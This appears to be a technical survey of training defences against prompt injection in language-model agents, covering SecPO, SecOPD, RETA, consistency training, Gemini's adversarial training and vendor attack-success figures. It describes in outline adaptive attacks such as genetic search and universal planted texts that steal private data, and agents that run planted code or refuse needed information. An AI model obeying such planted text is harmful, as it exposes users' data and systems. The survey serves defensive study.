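$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{undef}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{inj}}, z_{<t}),$$

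where $z_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The method is meant to correct answers that carry out both the user's task and the planted one. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and the planted text asks for an extra sentence about the seasons. A misled model explains biodiversity properly and then adds the sentence. Peng and colleagues point out that such an answer can be neither the chosen nor the rejected response in a DPO pair. Scoring each token separately lets training encourage the explanation and discourage the added sentence.

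SecOPD was trained on simple attacks like those used for Meta-SecAlign. On Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith, which Peng and colleagues describe as the strongest adaptive attack in their evaluation, succeeded in 9.0% of cases against SecOPD and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. For *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues then ran a genetic search for attacks against the SecOPD model and retrained the model on the attacks they had stored.

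| SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B, ASR | Simple training attacks | Stored attacks from SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| SEP, PISmith | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| SEP, genetic search | 86.7% | 34.4% |
| DTaP | 48.4% | 15.5% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Against genetic search, SecOPD with simple training attacks did barely better than Meta-SecAlign, so a clean-input target is not enough in this form. The SecPO loss might also do poorly without stronger training attacks, but this is an inference, because the two methods differ in other ways. The table does show that the stored attacks are useful for a defence other than the one that produced them.

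A single adaptive test can be misleading, since a defence can hold against PISmith and collapse under genetic search. SecPO held against both and against TAP, which is better evidence of robustness, but in all three attacks a language model writes the texts in ordinary prose, as in SecPO's training loop. None of the tests used human attackers, who outperformed automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

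### Agents and images

SecPO's training data contains only short written tasks with no tool calls, but the protection carried over to agents. The table compares the undefended Qwen3.6-27B with the versions trained with Meta-SecAlign and with the full SecPO recipe.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, AgentDojo, genetic search | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| ASR, DTaP | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
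| ASR, DTaP, injection on the user's topic | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |
| ASR, DTaP, several injections | 51.2% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Utility, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Utility, AgentDyn | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| Utility during attacks, DTaP | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |

The 8.8% figure represents seven successful attacks in 80 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3.6% to 17.2%. Even the upper end of that range is far below Meta-SecAlign's 78.8%, so the improvement is real, but 80 cases are too few to rank the model precisely against other strong models. For example, nine of the 80 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in the same test. As in the Meta-SecAlign tests, the software also repeated the user's request after each tool output.

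*Qwen3.6 27B Instruct SecPO*, Chen's model card for the released weights, gives 5.0% for this test, or four successes in 80. The card seems to predate the paper, and neither explains the difference. Most of their other security scores are identical. A difference of three cases is within chance, but the median cost of a successful attack also differs, at $40.20 on the card and $13.20 in the paper. Each median is based on a handful of successes.

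The paper's figures for attacker effort also leave out failed searches, which an attacker has to run too. Successful attacks took a mean of 227 attempts against SecPO and 109 against Meta-SecAlign, only about twice as many. But if every failed search used all 800 attempts, the attacker made about 8,600 attempts for each success against SecPO and about 325 against Meta-SecAlign. On that assumption, an attacker who can't tell in advance which cases will work needs about 26 times as many attempts per success against SecPO.

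DTaP's attacks are fixed, but Meta-SecAlign had hardly reduced their success, so the benchmark was not easy for this kind of training. In one case, the user wanted a diagnosis for a simulated patient, and planted text asked for a plausible but wrong one. The SecPO model gave the correct diagnosis, while the Meta-SecAlign model gave a false one. The search probably made planted tasks on the user's topic more common in the training data by tying the planted text to the real task.

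A model that resisted attacks by ignoring its data would do badly on AgentDyn. One task is to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, buy another pair for at most $100. The SecPO model found a rating of 3.2 and bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. It completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, the same share as the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign completed three more, a difference that chance could easily explain.

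Utility elsewhere hardly changed. The average over six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics rose from 46.9% to 47.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.9% to 89.1% on Qwen3.6-27B. The largest fall on any one test was 1.6 points, on school mathematics with the 8B model.

SecPO also protected against instructions hidden in images, although its training data contains only text. Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and others had earlier developed an adaptive attack that writes instructions onto a document image and revises them over up to 1,600 attempts. The attack tried to steal personal data, to make a simulated agent call a malicious tool, and to make OpenClaw, a real agent program, do the same. It succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign, but never against SecPO. Accuracy on ordinary questions about the same images fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%. Zero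 successes after 1,600 attempts is surprising, because text attacks still beat SecPO in about one in eight cases on SEP. This particular search may fail to make progress against the new model, so a different image attack would be a useful check.

### Attacks that still succeed

Chen and colleagues examined the seven successful AgentDojo attacks and 140 successful DTaP attacks. The planted text often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment, and the project's README listed an unrelated piece of code with weak cryptography among the requirements. The model made the repair, then wrote the code and ran it.

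In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the model also finished the user's task. The SecOPD study also found answers that do both tasks, and the way SecPO's training pairs are built may contribute to this pattern. In one of SecPO's stored training examples, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers, and the strengthened text asks for an anagram at the end of the response. The chosen response is the program, and the rejected response is the anagram alone. The expected failure is a program followed by an anagram, but neither stored response has that form, so SecPO's loss lowers its probability only indirectly. SecOPD addresses the problem directly, yet with the same stored attacks it did worse than SecPO under genetic search (34.4% against 13.3%). That comparison is not quite fair, because SecOPD trains a model to reason before it answers, and this test switched reasoning off.

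Attackers may also leave out instructions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false bug report that leads an agent to install a package the attacker controls. The agent draws the conclusion itself, as it does with a false memory, and a person might be deceived in the same way. The trainer could produce a clean version of the input, but the right answer is harder to decide, because an agent that ignored every bug report would be useless to a programmer.

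### How far the results can be trusted

The evidence comes from a preprint that shares authors with StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, and no outside group appears to have replicated or rebutted it. The team released its models, training data and attack code, which makes outside checks easier than usual. Its version of genetic search also has some outside support, since an author of the original attack confirmed the reproduction, and Chawin Sitawarin worked on both papers. But adaptive tests are so expensive that the team could not systematically check how much the results depend on the training settings.

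Two overlapping teams report very different results for Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B against the fixed SEP attacks: 28.9% from Peng and colleagues and 2.9% from Chen and colleagues. The teams judged success differently and may have used different reasoning settings. Both report 94.0% under PISmith.

SecPO depends on the surrounding software to label every piece of text correctly as trusted or untrusted. Many DTaP attacks are hidden in tool descriptions, which the test put in the untrusted input role. An application that loads tool descriptions as trusted instructions would lose this protection. On the model card, Chen warns developers never to put text from an attacker into the system or user roles, and says that applications designed to follow instructions in retrieved documents need a separate mechanism.

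Chen and colleagues also switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-27B for the main experiments, during both training and testing. They leave reasoning models to future work, although many agents now reason before they act. SecOPD covers reasoning models, but it rewards the model during training for reasoning as if the planted text were absent, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may find no sign of an attack.

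White-box attackers, who have access to the weights, fall outside SecPO's main threat model. A supplementary test compared two versions of the 8B model, one trained with the DPO loss and the other with the SecPO loss, both against the stronger attacks. GCG succeeded in 8.7% of cases against the DPO version and 5.8% against the SecPO version. A simpler attack, which uses the model's token representations to imitate the markers between roles, succeeded in 9.7% and 10.6% respectively. The SecPO loss made little difference in this test, although it had more than halved the success rates of the black-box attacks. White-box attacks remain a practical concern because the weights are public, as they are for Meta-SecAlign.

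Even perfect training on this target would leave a problem, because the model would behave as if the planted text did not exist. Asked to translate a document, it would translate everything except the planted sentence, which Hermon and colleagues' SecFid benchmark counts as dropped content. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data trains the model to disregard injected text, and suggest that better training data could teach it to process such text without obeying it. The clean-input reference would then also need to change, because the undefended model gives a low probability to a translation of a sentence that is not in its input.

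## Training on task relevance and on internal consistency

SecPO kept preference pairs but changed other parts of the method. Two other defences from 2026 don't use preference pairs, which helps to show whether earlier defences failed because of DPO or because of training in general. The first, RETA, trains an agent to check whether its next action serves the user's task (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). The second trains a model so that its internal state after reading planted text matches its state without that text (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*).

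### One input under each kind of training

Suppose a user asks an agent to add Friday's team lunch to the calendar. The agent opens a message that gives the time and place, but someone has added a request to the message for a reminder to water the office plants. In a preference pair for this input, the lunch entry would be the chosen response and the plant reminder the rejected one. DPO would then train the model to make the lunch entry more likely relative to the reminder.

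Activation consistency training (ACT) needs neither response. It uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. The trainer runs the undefended model on the message without the plant request and records the activations at the last few tokens before the answer. Training then adjusts the weights until the full message produces nearly the same activations at those tokens.

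Output consistency training, usually called BCT (bias-augmented consistency training), instead records the undefended model's answer to the clean message, then uses SFT to make that answer more likely given the full message. This amounts to training on Meta-SecAlign's chosen responses without the rejected ones.

RETA lets the agent carry out the whole task and then checks the calendar. The agent earns one reward if the plant reminder is absent, another if the lunch entry is present, and a smaller one for sound reasoning. An agent that made both entries, a case the usual preference pair does not include, would not earn the first reward.

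### Surface patterns and narrow training attacks

He and colleagues blame the failure of earlier defences on two faults. One is that they judge whether a text looks or behaves like an injection, so an attacker can reword the text without changing its aim. In their view, SecAlign trains the same kind of pattern recognition into the model's weights. They instead judge text against the user's request, which an attacker can't rewrite.

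Adversarial training can also cover too few kinds of attack. In a pilot study, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against Qwen3-4B, then trained the defence on the texts it produced. The attacking model's texts had converged on two phrasings that worked. The defended model resisted those, but its ASR under one unfamiliar fixed attack was 30.7%, compared with 25.7% for the undefended model. Genetic search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases.

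### How RETA trains the agent

1. An attacking model writes planted texts for the undefended model. Reinforcement learning rewards it when a text works and when the text uses an unfamiliar strategy.
2. To measure unfamiliarity, a language model describes the strategy behind each text. A program then picks out the most relevant of 32 basic strategies learned from earlier attacks, and a judge scores from 1 to 5 how well they explain the new text. A score of $s$ earns a diversity reward of $1 - (s-1)/4$, so a fully familiar strategy earns nothing. The program relearns the 32 strategies every 50 steps.
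3. SFT on about 2,000 examples teaches the agent to write out its reasoning before each tool call.
4. The agent attempts tasks that contain the stored attacks, and reinforcement learning favours the better attempts.

In the last step, each attempt $i$ receives the combined score

$$A_i = \hat r_{\text{security},i} + \hat r_{\text{utility},i} + 0.5\,\hat r_{\text{reasoning},i},$$

where the hat means that training measures each reward relative to other attempts at the same case. The reasoning reward comes from a judge model, which checks two conditions at every step. The agent must point out anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect it, and its planned tool calls must follow from the user's task alone.

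He and colleagues call this adversarial reinforcement learning, but every stored attack targeted the undefended model, so the attacks do not adapt to what the defended agent has learned. Once all of the agent's attempts at a case resist the planted text, the security term is zero for each attempt and the agent learns nothing more about resistance from that case.

### RETA's results

He and colleagues trained on three groups of tasks from AgentDyn and tested on AgentDojo, which has separate tasks but uses the same software. The fixed tests cover 420 cases with five attacks that the training attacker did not start from. The adaptive tests cover 40 cases with six black-box attacks, including genetic search, TAP and PISmith.

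| | Qwen3-4B, undefended | Qwen3-4B, Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3-4B, RETA | Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B, RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, fixed attacks | 33.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| ASR, adaptive attacks (average) | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.9% | 14.2% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| ASR, genetic search | 57.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| User's task done, fixed attacks | 44.5% | 58.5% | 59.2% | 33.0% | 35.1% | 36.3% |
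| User's task done, adaptive attacks | 57.5% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| User's task done, no attack | 61.9% | 64.9% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.4% |

Six defences based on prompts, filters or hidden checks did worse under adaptive attack, with average ASRs of 16.3% to 33.8% on Qwen3-4B and 7.1% to 18.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B, the ASR for one filter, PIGuard, rose from 3.3% under fixed attacks to 33.8% under adaptive ones.

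RETA's advantage over Meta-SecAlign is clear on Qwen3-4B, where the six adaptive attacks succeeded 7 times in 240 tries against RETA and 30 times against Meta-SecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B the counts were 9 and 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RETA did better on that model against genetic search, worse against two other attacks and equally well against the remaining three.

The adaptive attacks were also weak. For each model, He et al. chose 40 cases in which at least one of six simple fixed attacks had already worked on the undefended version. An attacker who tried all six would have succeeded every time, yet no adaptive attack on the undefended models succeeded in more than 57.5% of these cases for Qwen3-4B or 35.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The searches allowed at most 260 attempts per case and mostly used small attacking models. RETA's 7.5% attack success rate under genetic search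 is three successes in 40, so the true rate for this attack could be anywhere from 3% to 20%, and a stronger attacker would probably do better.

The comparison with Meta-SecAlign doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because RETA was trained on agent tasks very similar to the test, while the Meta-SecAlign recipe uses short written tasks. A test of RETA's components is more informative. It shows that replacing DPO with reinforcement learning achieved little while the training attacks stayed simple. On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on fixed attacks alone lowered the success rate of genetic search only from 57.5% for the undefended model to 50.0%. Training on the varied attacks lowered it to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning and separate rewards lowered it to 7.5%.

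### What RETA costs and where it fails

An agent trained with RETA took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long per task as the undefended agent, because it reasons before each tool call. On Qwen3-4B, it was more secure than Meta-SecAlign but completed fewer of the users' tasks under adaptive attack (55.8% against 69.2%).

He and colleagues examined the remaining failures. In some, the agent refused to use information it needed for the task. In others, it identified the planted task as untrusted and then called the tool that completed it. The reward depends mostly on how the whole run ends, and nothing checks whether each action follows from the reasoning before it.

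The second condition on reasoning may encourage these refusals. Taken literally, it rules out even the lunch entry, because the time and place come from the message and not from the user. It also rules out following instructions in a document, such as a shared to-do list, when the user has authorised them.

RETA's protection extended to other benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, RETA's ASR was 9.1% on ASB and 0.1% on InjecAgent, compared with 16.2% and 4.2% for Meta-SecAlign. Both tests used fixed attacks. He and colleagues didn't test human attackers, or attacks that work through an agent's memory or over several sessions.

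### The two consistency losses

Let $x_{\text{clean}}$ be the clean input, $x_{\text{inj}}$ the same input with planted text, and $y_{\text{clean}}$ the undefended model's answer to the clean input. BCT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x_{\text{inj}}).$$

ACT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t \in T} \big\| h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})[\ell,t] - h_{\text{undef}}(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t] \big\|^2.$$

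Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $T$ is the run of identical tokens at the end of both inputs. Like SecPO, both methods use the undefended model's behaviour on clean input as the target.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, devised activation consistency training (ACT) after an experiment with Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, and it resisted the suggestion 49% of the time. When they overwrote the prompt's activations with those from the same question without the suggestion, it resisted 86% of the time. ACT trains the model to produce those activations without this intervention. Training at every token position made the model behave erratically, so they restricted the loss to the ending that both prompts share.

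In Shah and colleagues' version for reasoning models, the shared ending is typically about six tokens long. It contains the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's, plus the first tokens of the reasoning. The loss therefore takes the same amount of compute however long the model reasons, whereas BCT must train on the whole reasoning trace, which can be thousands of tokens long.

The loss also constrains activations on only six tokens. If those activations exactly match the ones on the clean input, the model's next token will have the same probabilities as on the clean input. But every later token can still draw on the planted text, whose activations the loss doesn't constrain. Irpan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the 14% of cases in which copying activations failed.

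A jailbreak experiment suggests that the opening state can still have a large effect on the response. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to comply with a harmful request. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models often complied. Shah and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with injections, where the result may differ because the right response depends on the user's task rather than always being a refusal.

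### Attackers trained on each defended model

Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models on 500 clean inputs and 500 injected ones made with SecAlign's two simple attack forms. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of each model. Each attacker was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that made roughly 19,200 attempts during training. In the test, it wrote eight planted texts for each of 108 new AlpacaFarm cases, and the attack on a case counted as successful if any of the eight worked. The figures for fixed attacks are averages over four attacks on the full set of 208 cases.

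| ASR on AlpacaFarm | Fixed, undefended | Fixed, BCT | Fixed, ACT | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, BCT | Adaptive, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 17.8% | 34.2% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 27.6% | 39.3% | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
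| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

ACT usually held up better than BCT, but adaptive attackers still succeeded against it in 37% to 96% of cases. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR against ACT rose from below 1% to 59.3% with only eight attempts per case. Another table in the paper shows an ASR of 100% against both defences on Gemma-4-E4B.

BCT's better result on Phi-4-reasoning probably reflects damage to the model, whose accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%. ACT also lowered accuracy on the same tasks, from 88.8% to 72.1% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 80.0% to 68.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. It changed accuracy on the other three models by at most three points.

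The attackers used forms of text that the training data lacked, such as false claims of authority, but they always tried to make the answer begin with one particular word, as in SecAlign's main tests. Their attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been, since eight adaptive attempts on GPT-OSS-20B with ACT succeeded less often than the average fixed attack. Shah and colleagues did not test agents or white-box attackers.

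### DPO on the same data

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with SecAlign's DPO recipe on the same 500 injected inputs. The undefended model wrote both responses in each preference pair, including the full reasoning. Open-Prompt-Injection (OPI) is a set of classification tasks.

| Qwen3-8B | Undefended | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, OPI | 45.6% | 21.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| ASR, AlpacaFarm | 63.6% | 56.5% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
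| ASR, SEP | 72.0% | 49.9% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Accuracy, OPI with no attack | 80.7% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 80.4% | 75.6% | 78.9% | 76.8% |

These are all fixed attacks, and the paper gives no adaptive result for DPO. The settings also put DPO at a disadvantage. It had no clean examples and made only three passes over its 500 pairs, far fewer pairs than Meta-SecAlign had used. The scale factor $\alpha/r$ for its change to the weights was 0.125, compared with 2 for BCT and for ACT on this model. Shah and colleagues say they expected the recipe to do worse on a reasoning model.

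Too little training may not be the whole explanation. DPO lowered the MMLU score more than either alternative did, so it must have changed the model noticeably. Long responses could account for both results by letting DPO satisfy its loss through slight changes of style. They may also explain why DPO alone failed in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments.

DPO did better in Irpan and colleagues' tests, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. They trained each model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the manipulated one, so they regard DPO as a variant of BCT. Against jailbreaks, DPO often cut the attack success rate as much as BCT or more, but it made the models less willing to answer harmless requests. Against users who suggested wrong answers, it was very effective on Gemma 2 2B but the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results do not suggest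 that DPO is always the weaker method. BCT, which has no rejected response, has failed under adaptive attack, so dropping that response does not solve the problem.

### Useful hints and unfamiliar positions

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on clean input and that the added text should have no influence. If the first assumption is false, training can make the model's behaviour worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that models that already agreed with users too readily did so even more after this training, and that the change was statistically significant for ACT. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that ACT failed to reduce signs of frustration in a model, and argues that ACT works when the clean and manipulated prompts differ only by a short wrapper. The difference may be much larger when an agent has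 already acted on planted text.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested the second assumption in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods to disregard hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Before training, the models followed such hints on more than half of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. After training, correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Each method's loss is lowest when the model ignores the hint, so the training does not reward distinguishing correct hints from wrong ones.

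Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by making BCT's target answers depend on whether the hint was right, but the change mostly weakened the defence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had succeeded with mixed training against persuasion. The results may differ because a bare hint contains no evidence, which leaves the model with too little information to judge whether the hint is right.

The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hints to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence on either model. For hints that influenced the undefended Llama model about equally, ACT removed 82% of the influence when the hint came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Shah and colleagues varied the position of most of their injections, so their models may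 not share this weakness, but SecAlign had a similar one.

In the trained models, the components that carry a hint's influence to the answer were still active. Gupta and colleagues reset a few of them to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused. Resetting random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%. With ACT, most of the protection came from earlier layers, which weakened the hint's influence before it reached the components that carry it to the answer. A hint that gets past the earlier layers can therefore still change the answer.

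## Gemini and other deployed models: repeated training against new attacks

The defences described so far come mostly from research on open models. Companies also train their commercial models to resist planted text, usually with more computing power and less published detail. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) gives a fairly full account of how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0, trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked, and then attacked the new model. The figures below describe only these two models, which are now old.

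### One planted text for many users

The tests simulate a user who asks Gemini to summarise an email or a meeting invitation. The conversation already contains private information, such as a passport number. An attacker plants text in the email or invitation to make Gemini send them this information by calling a second tool. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working tool call that contains the private information.

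The attacker cannot see the conversation, so Shi and colleagues looked for a single text that would work in many of them. They generated 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario, tuned the planted text on some and measured its success on 500 others. The adaptive tests in *SecPO* instead tuned a separate text for every case, which is easier for the attacker. If $s(x,a)$ is again 1 when text $a$ succeeds in case $x$ and 0 otherwise, then

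$$\max_{a}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i,a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a}\, s(x_i,a).$$

The left side shows the ASR of the best single text, and the right side shows the ASR of the best text for each case. A high value on the left is more worrying, because an attacker could send the same email to thousands of people.

Three automated searches produced the texts. Two, Actor–Critic and Beam Search, use the probability that Gemini assigns to the tool call the attacker wants. The third, a version of TAP, uses only Gemini's output. In every scenario, at least one search found a text that worked in over 70% of the test conversations with undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

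### Turning attacks into training data

The team built the training data in three steps.

1. They generated varied conversations with many different tools and kinds of private information.
2. They ran the three searches, then had a language model adapt the successful texts to new situations. This last step produced thousands more attacks.
3. For each successful attack, they had the model answer again with a warning placed after the retrieved text, which told it not to reveal private information. They kept only answers that completed the user's request and ignored the planted instruction.

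Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemini on the attacked conversations and these good answers. The training inputs apparently leave out the warning, so the model learns to respond as if the warning were there. Like Meta-SecAlign, this approach takes the good answers from the model's own output to avoid changing its ordinary behaviour. In their published example, the trained model also tells the user about the suspected attack.

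This stage is SFT. The team combined it with reinforcement learning, about which they give few details, and they do not describe using DPO.

### Gemini before and after training

Shi and colleagues ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 with no external defences. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. "Queries" is the number of requests the search made to Gemini before it found its best text.

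| Scenario and search | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 | Queries, Gemini 2.0 | Queries, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email, Actor–Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar, Actor–Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | – |

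The report summarises this as an average reduction of about 47%, but the drop is 47 percentage points, from an average of 89% to 42%. An attacker would choose the search that works best, which was TAP in both scenarios. With the best search, the ASR fell by 46 points for email and only five for the calendar. Training also did not make TAP's search any longer.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust on a fixed test. The team used 1,799 prompts that contained planted texts tuned against Gemini 2.0 and involved five tools absent from the training data. The ASR was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone. Some of the drop may not be due to the training, since a text tuned to one model often works less well on another.

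A larger problem with the comparison is that Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made it more vulnerable to attacks written in ordinary language, so the training may have helped more than it appears to have in the table. Only a test of Gemini 2.5 without the training could settle this. The same problem weakens their claim that the training did no noticeable harm to general performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on the LMArena leaderboard, level with other top models, but we don't know what it would have scored without the training.

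The 0% for Beam Search also doesn't prove that Gemini 2.5 resists every attack of that kind. In earlier tests of eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attack texts tuned against the undefended model worked better than those tuned against the defended model in eight of 24 comparisons. The team suspects that some defences give a search poor feedback without making the model secure. A failed adaptive search is therefore weak evidence of security unless attacks tuned against the undefended model also fail.

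### Adding a warning to the trained model

Shi and colleagues also combined the training with the warning they had used to write the good answers. They tested this in the calendar scenario, where TAP had done best.

| ASR, calendar, TAP | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination beat either defence alone, but the warning accounted for most of the improvement. Training made more difference once the warning was in place, when it stopped about two-fifths of the attacks that still succeeded. The warning worked very well on Gemini 2.0, yet a model trained on answers written using the warning still failed 94.6% of the time. Apparently the training taught Gemini to answer known attacks as if the warning were present, but not new ones.

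A developer could not simply add this warning to a product, because it tells the model not to reveal private information, and users sometimes want an assistant to do so, such as when sending a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also think the warning is probably better suited to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than to longer attacks.

### OpenAI trains an attacker

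OpenAI describes its method in two posts and a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduces GPT-Red, an attacking model trained by self-play. It trains alongside a varied group of defending models in simulated settings, where it may control part of a web page, a file or a tool's output. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and complete their original task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything.

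After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way for every production model since GPT-5.3. This resembles SecPO's search for strong training attacks, but OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs.

GPT-Red also outperformed human attackers on a copy of a public prompt-injection challenge, breaking GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios compared with their 13%. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had found that humans outperformed weaker automated attacks. The newer result is OpenAI's own and needs outside confirmation, but it suggests that tests without human attackers may be less lenient than they were.

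OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company extended this approach to its newest flagship model. The card calls the method adversarial training but does not name the loss, so it is unclear whether the company used DPO.

In OpenAI's own single-attempt tests, the average ASR for instructions hidden in third-party content fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, to 0.21% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages do not give the chance of a breach in real use. The card does not specify whether production safeguards were on during these tests.

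The attacks in those tests come from GPT-Red, the kind of attacker OpenAI also used for training. For jailbreaks, OpenAI tested Astra against attackers it had kept out of training, but it reports no equivalent internal test in the card's section on prompt injection.

Another result in the card shows that the form of the planted text can matter a lot. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where planted messages urged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, although it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Astra followed none of the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate.

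### Anthropic's figures, with safeguards on and off

Anthropic has published results that separate the model's performance from that of the safeguards around it. For *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment.

| ASR, browser use | Model alone | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
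| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the reduction came from the improved safeguards. The rates are shares of all attacks, not of environments, so they cannot be compared with figures such as ASR@800.

According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success rates over repeated attempts against an agent that operates a graphical interface with extended thinking on. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards. A single ASR for Opus 4.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the environment, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

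Later models did better. Anthropic reports that the largest safety gains for agents between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. With that sample size, the true attack success rate could still be about 2%, and interpreting the result also depends on the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

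Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

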